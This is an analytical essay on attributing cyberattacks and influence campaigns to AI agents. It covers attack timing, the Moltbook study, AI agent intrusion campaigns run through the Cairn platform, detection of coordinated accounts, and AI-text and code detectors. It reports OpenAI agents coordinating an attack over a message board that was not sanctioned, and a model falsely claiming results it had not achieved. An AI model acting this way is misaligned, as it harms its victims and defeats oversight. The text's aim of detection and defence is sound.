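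*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts Hutchins's advice on defence but objects to his evidence. One complaint is that he trusts CrowdStrike's breakout times but dismisses the 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks it reports, when both come from the same company's data. This is partly fair, since the choice of customers and cases could distort both figures. However, an analyst can read a breakout time from a log, whereas counting attackers who use AI requires judging whether each one used it, which is the inference in dispute. Hutchins therefore has some reason to trust the breakout times more.

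flyingpenguin also points out that criminals could have used generative AI before ChatGPT. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot opened to the public in June 2021, and the GPT-3 model dropped its waiting list that November. CrowdStrike's graph starts in 2021, so it includes only a short period that was clearly free of such tools. Still, it seems unlikely that these early tools did much to speed up intrusions.

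A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot check Hutchins's impression that criminals rarely use AI. He is also not a disinterested observer, since *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) lists him as a principal threat researcher, apparently at Expel. flyingpenguin adds cases he leaves out, including an amateur in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least fourteen companies. That case suggests AI can make up for a lack of skill, but it is not evidence about speed.

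Hugging Face's own explanation is a better answer to Hutchins. In a passage quoted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), the company says that AI agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". SQL Slammer spread so fast because it used one flaw over and over, but it had no other way into a computer without that flaw. The agents at Hugging Face were far slower at each action but could look for another way in. So Hutchins seems right that the number of actions per minute is nothing new, but his examples don't show that earlier automation could replace a failed plan so quickly.

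### Working hours

Investigators have long used working hours to estimate where a human hacking group is based. They collect the times of logins, commands and file changes over weeks or months, convert them to different time zones, and look for one in which the activity resembles an ordinary working day. Activity from 01:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, would fit a nine-to-six day at UTC+8, which is the time in China, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. A pause on one country's public holidays can help investigators choose between them. The method gives only a rough location, and it can go wrong if members of the group work at night or live in different countries.

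Activity around the clock is unlikely to come from one person, but a team working in shifts could produce it and scripts often do, so it is weak evidence that an AI was involved.

Activity that follows human hours can still come from an AI agent, because agents often start and stop when people tell them to. A shopping agent that acts when its owner asks will tend to be active when its owner is. METR found that activity on the message board that agents at OpenAI used to coordinate the Hugging Face attack grew as more batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July. Many agents then stopped early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but large parts of two batches with different starting times ended at the same time. Someone who saw only the victim's logs might have mistaken this for a human team finishing its shift.

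The attack also peaked on a Saturday, when most office workers are off. This is only weak evidence against a human group, because criminals may prefer weekends, when fewer defenders are at work.

### Regular intervals on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to use timing to separate posts that AI agents made on their own from those that people had prompted. It studied Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026 and was meant only for AI agents. The agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and write manifestos against humanity. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent.

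The method depends on OpenClaw, the harness behind Moltbook's agents. OpenClaw has a timer, called a heartbeat, that wakes an agent to check the site and decide whether to post. For Moltbook, the checks were at least four hours apart. Li reasoned that agents left to themselves would post at fairly even intervals, while people would prompt their agents at irregular times. The study measures this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

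CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their average. If an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the CoV is 0.18. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.2 hours and the CoV is 1.3.

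Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts received a classification.

| CoV | Li's category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

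Li treats the first two categories (15.3% combined) as autonomous and the last two (54.8% combined) as human-influenced. The autonomous accounts make up 2.7% of all accounts in the data. Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including the claims of consciousness and the religion, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account, but for two of them the first author's timing was inconclusive.

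Regular gaps are evidence of a timer, but an ordinary script can use one too. One account on Moltbook posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart, which Li attributes to a script with a speed limit. The CoV calculation leaves out comments, but a script that wrote posts as regularly would count as an autonomous agent. The median account in the autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day, while a four-hour timer allows only six checks a day, so many of these accounts must have been following some other schedule or posting several times per check. Posting several times per check would normally make their gaps less even.

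Irregular gaps can also come from an agent that wakes exactly every four hours but posts only when it finds something to say. If it posts at each check with the same probability *p*, independently of earlier checks, its CoV will tend towards √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks would then have a CoV of about 0.71, which Li classes as mixed. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks.

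A bigger problem is that Moltbook went offline in the middle of the study because of the security flaw and came back on 3 February. Li reports excluding gaps of less than a second from the calculation but doesn't mention excluding the shutdown. If the shutdown was included, an account that posted every four hours for fourteen days, except for a 48-hour gap while the site was down, would have a CoV of 1.1. Li's method would classify that account as human-influenced even if no person had intervened.

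Li's main check on the method uses the same shutdown. Every agent needed a new login token afterwards, so a person had to reconnect it. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction came back first and that the classification therefore reflects a real difference.

But the paper's overall share of irregular accounts is 54.8%, not 36.9%. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier analysis, since the paper reports lower preliminary estimates of human influence. With 54.8% as the baseline, the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33. The missing posts during the shutdown could explain some of the remaining difference. Accounts that returned within six hours had probably been active before the shutdown, so many would have a long gap in their record that newer accounts didn't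 have.

The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. Another passage gives the start as 1 February, a day later, which would fit 44 hours.

The paper interprets the agents' return after the shutdown in two opposite ways. It says that human-operated agents came back first, but it also reports that 47.9% of active accounts were autonomous between 3 and 6 February and attributes this to timer-driven agents resuming before people did. The two findings cover different periods and could both be correct, but the explanations contradict each other. If either order of return counts as support, the shutdown is a weak test.

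Li also compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence: content (such as promotional language or phrases that suggest a completed task) and the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that the signs capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but if timing and content both indicated whether a person was prompting an agent, they should agree more often than chance across a mixed group of accounts, even if their errors were independent. The other two signs therefore don't support the timing method.

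Li completed the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges that the study had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the results against. Li suggests that future experiments use agents whose prompting the researchers know about, to measure how often the method is wrong.

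## Scale and coordination

A company can measure from its own logs how fast an intruder worked, but it usually can't tell whether the same intruder tried a hundred other companies that week. Scale here means the number of targets one actor deals with. Coordination means that several accounts or agents act together more closely than independent actors would. Detecting either requires combining observations from many targets. A single victim can almost never do this, but security vendors, online platforms and AI providers sometimes can.

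### Why size alone proves little

Criminals ran very large operations long before AI agents existed. In 2025, Dutch and US authorities dismantled a network that had been renting out hijacked devices since 2004 so customers could hide behind other people's internet connections. It advertised more than 7,000 connections a day, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). Like other botnets, it could grow without anyone having to consider each device individually.

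Other large operations depend on people. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal groups might be forcing at least 120,000 people held in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. These workers may talk to a victim for weeks, so even a huge number of patient, personal conversations could be the work of people.

It is more useful to ask how an attack's cost grows with the number of targets, a distinction that Cormac Herley of Microsoft explained in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016). If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then:

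scalable attack: C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

non-scalable attack: C(N) ∝ N

In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people attacked costs much less than twice as much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* notes that once a criminal has the equipment, sending 10 million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Worms and spam are also scalable. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets because each one requires separate work. Herley's examples include looking up where a victim went to school to answer a security question, and guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog.

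People who attack in this second way also have a base-rate problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker profits only if at least one attempt in 20 pays off. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that the attacker then needs a visible trait that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Without one, the wasted attempts, which Herley describes as the attacker's false positives, cost more than the successes bring in.

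Herley's argument leads to a rough guide to what a joined record would suggest:

| | Same treatment for every target | Different treatment for each target |
|---|---|---|
| Few targets | Almost anyone | A skilled person or small group |
| Many targets | A script, worm or botnet | A large staff, or AI agents |

Tailored treatment of many targets is the most informative sign of AI, because a script can't easily produce it and a small group of people wouldn't have time to. An investigator still has to rule out a large staff. Scam compounds have one, and ransomware groups in effect have one too when they recruit dozens of independent hackers and share the proceeds with them. A large staff tends to leave traces, such as wage payments, recruitment adverts, and differences in skill and habit between workers.

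Tailored campaigns may also escape notice for longer. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people is very visible and soon alerts defenders. If each victim sees something different, they have less to recognise in each other's reports.

### The campaign that Snorre Fagerland found

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the clearest example of tailored attacks on many targets. He was searching the web for copies of Cairn that users had accidentally left open to the public. Cairn is a free platform that gives a problem to a group of AI agents and coordinates their work. Its author says it wasn't designed for hacking. From about 2 October, Fagerland found around two dozen copies in malicious use and could watch the attacks as they happened.

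Satter's Reuters report *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes a hacker who wrote in Chinese and, from 25 September, directed agents at online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had compromised more than 100. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per successful intrusion.

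NorForge attributed 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects it tracked to the Chinese-speaking group, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, but Reuters counted more than 1,200 sites. Reuters may have counted later, or one project may have covered several sites. The cost is Fagerland's estimate, made without seeing a bill. The evidence for many of the successes may also come from the agents' own records. SharkNinja, an appliance maker, confirmed a breach of a product support site, and two smaller businesses said they had been compromised, but most of the listed victims didn't reply to Reuters.

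How many people would the same work have required? Counting only the successful intrusions gives a low estimate:

100 intrusions × 23 hours = 2,300 hours

The campaign had been running for about three weeks. One person working 40 hours a week would have put in 120 hours in that time, so the successes alone amount to full-time work for about 19 people. If the more than 1,000 failed attempts took as long as the successes, the total is 1,139 attempts × 23 hours, or about 26,200 hours, which is full-time work for about 218 people.

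The true figure is hard to place between the two because no average has been published for the failed attempts. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* applies the 23 hours to every attempt, but Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) applies it only to the successful ones. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. The agent may have spent some of the 23 hours waiting for slow scans, during which a person could have worked on another site. A skilled hacker might also have found the way in sooner, or given up sooner. Even so, it seems unlikely that one person could have done this by hand.

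AI agents haven't made such attacks scalable in Herley's sense. Each new site still takes its own hours and tokens, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. But the cost per target is now very low. NorForge put the average at about $5 per task, including failed and abandoned ones, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026). If one attempt in ten succeeded, the hacker would recover the cost of the tokens if a compromised shop was worth $50 on average. A person paid $20 an hour would cost $460 for a single 23-hour intrusion, even with no failed attempts. At $5 an attempt, hackers have much less need to choose targets carefully, and that need was one of the main things protecting ordinary businesses from these attacks.

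No victim could have made these calculations. Each shop's logs would have contained about a day of attempts, which would have looked like the work of one patient intruder, or perhaps two or three people taking turns. The shops could have discovered the campaign by comparing logs, but only if something linked the attempts, such as a shared internet address. Fagerland had a much better link, because the hacker's own control panels listed all the attacks. Those panels also showed that AI agents were doing the work. So by the time anyone could measure the campaign's scale, there was already stronger evidence of AI than the scale itself.

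### Other campaigns against many targets

Several other groups have used Cairn in a similar way. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. The attackers gained access to systems or data at ten of them. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Unit 42 believes that one person or a small team attacked all 19 within two weeks. Some operations took 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours, as expected if the effort depended on the target. A person had prepared at least one of the tasks, which came with a list of network addresses and shared passwords for a supplier's sites.

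Amazon's account of a campaign against East Asian universities shows tailored effort more clearly. At one university, agents spent about 16 hours on a single server without success. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords. That failed too, and they got in through a previously unreported flaw in a medical imaging program. Herley would have classed the research into usernames as non-scalable work, since it is useless against any other university. Here too, Amazon learned about the attack from an unprotected copy of Cairn. In one session, a human operator pointed the agents towards a second university's network.

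AI agents can also carry out attacks that look scalable. The security company GreyNoise describes an attacker who worked out a method in a private test environment, then used hundreds of agents to compromise at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a printer management program, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Because the victims all ran the same product, someone comparing them might have thought the attack was the work of an ordinary script. The same may be true of a campaign that Amazon reported in February 2026. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* says that a low-skilled attacker used AI to get into more than 600 corporate firewalls in 55 countries in 39 days.

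A large number of targets may also give the wrong idea of what the AI achieved, because it only measures what the AI attempted. In another case, a Chinese-speaking attacker's agent scanned more than 460 targets, and the attacker breached at least three organisations, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). Unit 42 found that the agent searched for targets and launched attacks by itself, but that the confirmed damage came from manual work.

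In that case, the agent exposed the operation by accidentally publishing its working files. Similarly, researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server used by the amateur who broke into fourteen companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. In a fraud case, researchers linked more than 200 websites to a single group and knew that AI had written them because the group had left its prompts in the sites' code, as Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports. Nobody inferred the use of AI from the number of targets in any of these cases.

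### How platforms find coordinated accounts

Social media companies have the most practice at connecting observations across accounts, because they can see all the accounts on their sites. Meta's rules against "coordinated inauthentic behavior" cover groups of fake accounts that work together to mislead people. The rules concern what the accounts do together and whether they hide who is behind them, regardless of whether a person, a script or an AI wrote the posts.

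Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a kind of action that independent accounts would seldom have in common, such as posting the same image or using the same hashtags in the same order.
2. Link each pair of accounts according to how many of these actions they share.
3. Work out how much sharing chance would produce, and drop the links that fall below a threshold.
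4. Group the remaining accounts into clusters and have people review them.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose that 10,000 accounts each share 50 links, picked at random from the same 10,000 links. Two accounts will have an average of 0.25 links in common (50 × 50 ÷ 10,000), and the chance that a given pair has five or more in common is only about one in 220,000. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so around 230 pairs would reach five by chance. Raising the threshold to eight reduces the expected number of such pairs to about 0.005, so almost any pair that reaches it deserves a closer look.

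Real accounts favor popular links instead of choosing at random. Suppose each account shares 50 links, half of them from the same 100 popular news stories. Two unconnected accounts will then have about six of those stories in common on average (25 × 25 ÷ 100 = 6.25), and a threshold of five shared links would flag most pairs on the site. Analysts therefore give popular items less weight, or compare accounts only with others that follow the same subject, because a poorly chosen comparison group can make ordinary football fans look coordinated.

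Even a correct statistical result shows only that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. Fan clubs, trade unions and local party branches often coordinate openly, so reviewers also look for deception, such as stolen profile pictures, accounts that list different countries but share an internet connection, or a batch of accounts registered within a few minutes of each other.

Repeated wording is a less useful sign of coordination than it used to be. Botnets used to post the same sentence thousands of times, but a language model can write a different version for each account. Accounts in one campaign still have to promote the same people, products or causes, usually during the same events, so comparing links, targets and timing may still work where comparing wording fails. This helps to find the campaign but doesn't show whether AI wrote the posts, because accounts run by a team of paid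 writers would show the same pattern.

### Three causes of similar behaviour

Many accounts or agents may behave alike for at least three reasons. They may take instructions from a common controller. They may be communicating with each other, as OpenAI's agents did on the unsanctioned message board that METR investigated. Or they may be copies of the same model that respond in the same way to the same situation, without any contact.

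| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Common controller | Many accounts change subject or stop at once; they share servers, payments or login details |
| Communication | Something that one agent discovers appears soon afterwards in another agent's actions |
| Copies of one model | Similar answers to similar prompts, including from users who have nothing to do with each other |

The last cause of similar wording is that different language models can independently produce similar text. This cause is new, and investigators could easily mistake it for one of the others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the answers called time either a river or, less often, a weaver, although the models came from different companies and had no contact with each other. Similar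 wording may therefore not even show that two accounts use the same model.

When people write with the same AI model, they are more likely to use the same phrase by chance. Suppose one person in 100 would use a certain phrase when writing about a subject, while a particular model uses it in 30% of its answers. Two unconnected people writing without the model would both use the phrase in one case out of 10,000. Two unconnected users of the model would both get it in nine cases out of 100, which is 900 times as often. An analyst who had measured the baseline on posts written by people would mistake these matches for strong evidence of coordination.

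A hundred residents might object to a new road and each ask the same AI assistant to write a letter to the council. The letters would probably be similar, and a council officer could suspect a fake campaign even though every letter came from a real person with a real opinion. The similarity here is evidence that an AI wrote the letters, but not that anyone coordinated them, and no AI agent decided to send them. To test for coordination, the officer would have to compare the letters with what the same assistant writes for unconnected people who make a similar request.

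Copies can also act at similar times. Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on the same kind of timer, and trading programs that follow similar rules may sell together when a price falls. In both cases the software or the surroundings cause the similar timing, so a lack of visible messages between the agents doesn't mean that they are hiding them.

Communication between agents is easier to show if investigators can follow a piece of information. Suppose one agent finds an unusual file name on a server, and ten minutes later another agent, which has never visited that server, requests the file by name. Copies of one model might independently guess a common file name, but they wouldn't guess a long random one. Either the second agent got the name from the first, or somebody passed it on, and investigators usually need records of the channel between the agents to tell which.

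Coordination often has more than one cause. In Fagerland's campaign, one person set the goal, and Cairn's agents exchanged results on a shared board. The agents may also have run on the same model, since a component's name suggested that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was running inside Anthropic's Claude Code.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulated an influence campaign on a social network and varied how the campaign's agents could organise. Agents that knew only which other accounts were on their side coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed a strategy and voted on it. If this also holds outside a simulation, a controller might only need to give the agents a goal and a list of allies. Investigators would then find strong coordination but no stream of orders and no planning messages. However, the simulated users were also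 language models and may have reacted to the campaign more predictably than people would.

### What influence campaigns have shown

The earliest well-documented botnet of this kind dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for posts containing "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests. Many of the results came from people quoting the chatbot, but one group of accounts also linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Using the phrase and the links together, Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. The accounts followed and replied to each other, used stolen pictures and mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

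Researchers needed the links and replies to show that fox8 was a campaign, and the careless phrase to show that a language model had written some of its posts. The general-purpose bot detectors and AI-text detectors they tried couldn't reliably tell these accounts from human ones. It is unclear how much the model decided, because a simple script could have asked ChatGPT for a post every few hours and published whatever came back, including the refusals.

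Researchers at the University of Zurich later ran an experiment in which nobody publicly identified the AI accounts until the researchers disclosed them. For four months from November 2024, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed the other user's age, sex, location and politics from their past posts, and the comment was tailored to those guesses.

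Users on the forum award a point to comments that change their minds. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned these points three to six times as often as human ones. This figure is uncertain because the human comments came from ordinary users and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to receive one kind or the other. The moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, and the moderators made it public in April. The forum's users and many academics objected strongly, and the researchers decided not to publish.

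According to the draft, no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Each user saw only one helpful stranger, much as each online shop in Fagerland's campaign saw only one intruder. Reddit had a wider view and said afterwards that it had detected many of the accounts as fake. It may not have known an AI was involved, since a platform can recognise a fake account from how someone registered or used it. The experiment also wasn't fully AI-driven, because a researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

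AI providers can see how such campaigns use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. This is closer to AI-driven activity than fox8 because the model chose actions as well as words. A platform could have discovered that the personas worked together, but Anthropic could see which decisions the model was making.

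OpenAI had a similar advantage with a campaign of Chinese origin that it described in a June 2025 threat report. The people behind the campaign used ChatGPT to write a post and then a set of comments replying to it, so that readers would see what looked like a real conversation between several people. OpenAI could see from its records that one set of users had generated the whole conversation. Those users had also asked ChatGPT to help write staff performance reviews describing their work on the campaign, so people were clearly still organising it.

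Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that future campaigns could need far less human work. They describe a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. A swarm could join a community, learn how its members talk, and make it seem that many people there hold the same view.

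The article is a policy argument and doesn't measure how common swarms are or how well they persuade people. Its detection proposals include testing detectors on simulated swarms and continuously monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination. These seem sensible, but the monitoring, like the methods platforms already use, could expose a group of accounts without showing what was running them. It is also unclear how much coordination would remain visible if every persona had its own history and style. A swarm has to push in a common direction to be useful, which gives investigators something to look for, but sincere people who agree with each other do the same. The better a swarm imitates such a group, the more false alarms a detector would have to accept to catch it.

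Some of the largest campaigns still appear to employ many people. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had described an effort to harass and discredit critics of the Chinese government. The effort involved hundreds of human operators and thousands of fake accounts. Someone who found only the accounts and knew how cheaply an AI can run them might well have guessed that few people were involved. OpenAI learned about the staff because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the operation. Its investigators then matched some events in those reports to real activity online.

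## Style: wording, code and characteristic errors

Many people first suspect an AI because of how something reads. Style can show that an AI model probably wrote a message or program, but not that an AI decided to send or run it.

A person may be behind a report that AI wrote, as happened with bug reports to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 dealing with reports of security flaws that AI models had made up. People sent these reports, many of them hoping for a reward. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, he calls the human involved "just a copy-and-paste proxy". Even if the AI wrote the whole report, a person had chosen curl as the target and submitted the result.

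An AI agent can also send text that a person wrote, or attack a server with standard tools that people wrote years ago. A lack of AI style is therefore only weak evidence that no AI agent was involved.

### How AI-text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of *n* words:

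perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity suggests that an AI wrote the text. Detectors may also measure burstiness, which is how much sentences vary in length and predictability. Human writing tends to vary more than AI writing.

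Other detectors are classifiers, trained on many texts known to come from a person or an AI. They learn which features separate the two groups. They can pick up more than predictability, but it is hard to find out what they have learned. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism detector can show the copied passage, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. An investigator therefore cannot check the verdict against the text.

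### False positives

People with a limited vocabulary also write predictably. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven early detectors on essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly attributed more than half of these essays to AI, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged significantly fewer of them, so an AI's help could make a person's writing look more human to a detector. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

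In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers and on professionally edited versions of them. The false positive rates on human-written texts ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector with a rate of 100% is useless, but one with a rate of 0% isn't necessarily good, since it may never flag anything. More seriously, the same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, so at least some of the detectors are measuring something besides AI authorship.

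Short texts are especially hard to classify. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, suggests a minimum of 300 words and says that its false positive rates for native and non-native writers differ significantly only below that length. Many phishing emails, posts and code comments are much shorter. If a detector averages over words and the words vary independently, the noise in its score shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so the score of a 30-word message would be about three times as noisy as that of a 300-word one.

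Detectors also do badly when people and AI write a text together. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, reports poor results when authorship alternates often or when a person has edited the AI's sentences. It also reports many false positives in the literature reviews of academic papers, presumably because these are formulaic. Bank notices and delivery messages, which phishing emails imitate, are formulaic too. Detectors can also miss text that an AI has revised itself. In the tests of the seven early detectors, the detection rate for ChatGPT's college application essays fell from as much as 100% to at most 13% after ChatGPT revised them.

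### AI-written spam and phishing

Researchers can estimate how much spam or phishing AI writes by running a detector over a large collection of messages and counting the flags. That count needs a correction for the detector's errors:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 30% of the messages and catches 90% of those that AI wrote. If its false positive rate is 1%, the true share of AI-written messages is about 33%. If its false positive rate is 20%, the true share is only 14%. Park and colleagues found that false positive rates differ widely between detectors, so an estimate without a measured rate isn't worth much.

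Researchers can estimate that rate from spam sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because people or simple templates produced nearly all of it. The estimate is rough, since spammers have changed their subjects and templates since then. Researchers also have to decide whether one AI-written text sent to a million people counts once or a million times.

As AI-written messages become more common, AI wording becomes weaker evidence of an AI agent. Suppose that agents always write their own messages and that a perfect detector can recognise AI-written text. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how many of the messages that people send were also written by AI:

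| Share of people's messages that AI wrote | Likelihood ratio for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

At curl, the share is probably near the bottom of this table. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, that almost every security report now used AI to some degree. He could tell from the wording, and from reports that duplicated each other in more detail than he thought people could manage independently. Because nearly all senders used AI tools, he could no longer use the wording to pick out a report that an agent had sent by itself.

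### Code from AI agents

Code provides better data than email because AI agents often sign it. On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, each saved change is called a commit and has a short message. To ask a project to adopt commits, a programmer or agent submits them as a pull request with a description.

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied 33,580 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A classifier using 41 features, such as commit message length, comment density and the number of conditional ("if") statements, identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. Codex stood out for multiline commit messages, Cursor for bullet points and links in its descriptions, and Claude Code for its many conditional statements and comments.

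That score depends mostly on Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests. If each agent counts equally, the average is about 89%. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code, the rarest of the five agents, and attributed most of the rest to Devin. The data included no human pull requests, so the result doesn't show that the classifier could tell an agent from a person.

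Ghaleb's later study, *AgenTag* (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removed the names, links and signatures by which agents identify themselves. On equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, it told the two apart with an F1 score of 89%. Nearly all of the evidence came from the descriptions and commit messages, and the code added very little. Studies of human programmers, by contrast, have found that their code is what identifies them.

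Agents don't write half of all commits, though. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects and tested detectors on recent ones, keeping the real share of agent commits, 5.9%. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for a detector that learns which words and symbols agents use.

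| What the detector had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.859 |
| Message only | 0.859 |
| Code only | 0.716 |
| Code only, Claude Code against human commits of similar size | 0.533 |
| Message and code, Claude Code, after training only on other agents | 0.524 |

The code alone is almost useless for telling AI commits from human ones of similar size. Naming habits hardly help either. Claude Code and Copilot used capitals to join words in a name, as in "userName", about as often as people in the same projects did. The most visible difference was the length of commit messages, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for a person.

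When the detector used both message and code, it found about half of the agent commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from agents. A flag raised the odds that a commit came from an agent from about 1:16 to about 1:2, a likelihood ratio of about 8, compared with 90 for the good test in the earlier worked example. At a ratio of 8, a flag would raise a starting chance of one in 10,000 to only about one in 1,250.

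The real figure might be somewhat better, because Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it carried no recognised sign of AI. Some of the false alarms may have been commits by agents whose users had turned the signature off. Often nobody can check whether AI wrote a piece of code. In one case the researchers describe, the maintainer of a media player rejected a contribution of 8,770 new lines as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only provided autocompletion.

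These marks also change over time. A detector that Horikawa and colleagues trained in June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot the following month. Its AUC was down to 0.61 in May 2026 but recovered to 0.78 by August without retraining. The drop probably occurred because fewer of Copilot's commits contained its standard template for a few months. People's commit messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, which makes agents harder to pick out.

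An investigator who finds an unknown program on a hacked server has less to go on than these researchers. The program's author may have used an agent that no detector was trained on, and there may be no commit message. Investigators also have no comparable collection of signed attacks to learn from. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that knowledge of the signatures of agents that carry out cyberattacks was "almost entirely lacking".

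### Invented commands and repeated dead ends

Mistakes can be more revealing than style. Language models sometimes generate fabricated information, and an agent may act on it. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a campaign against about thirty organisations in which the model's output included false claims about its own results.

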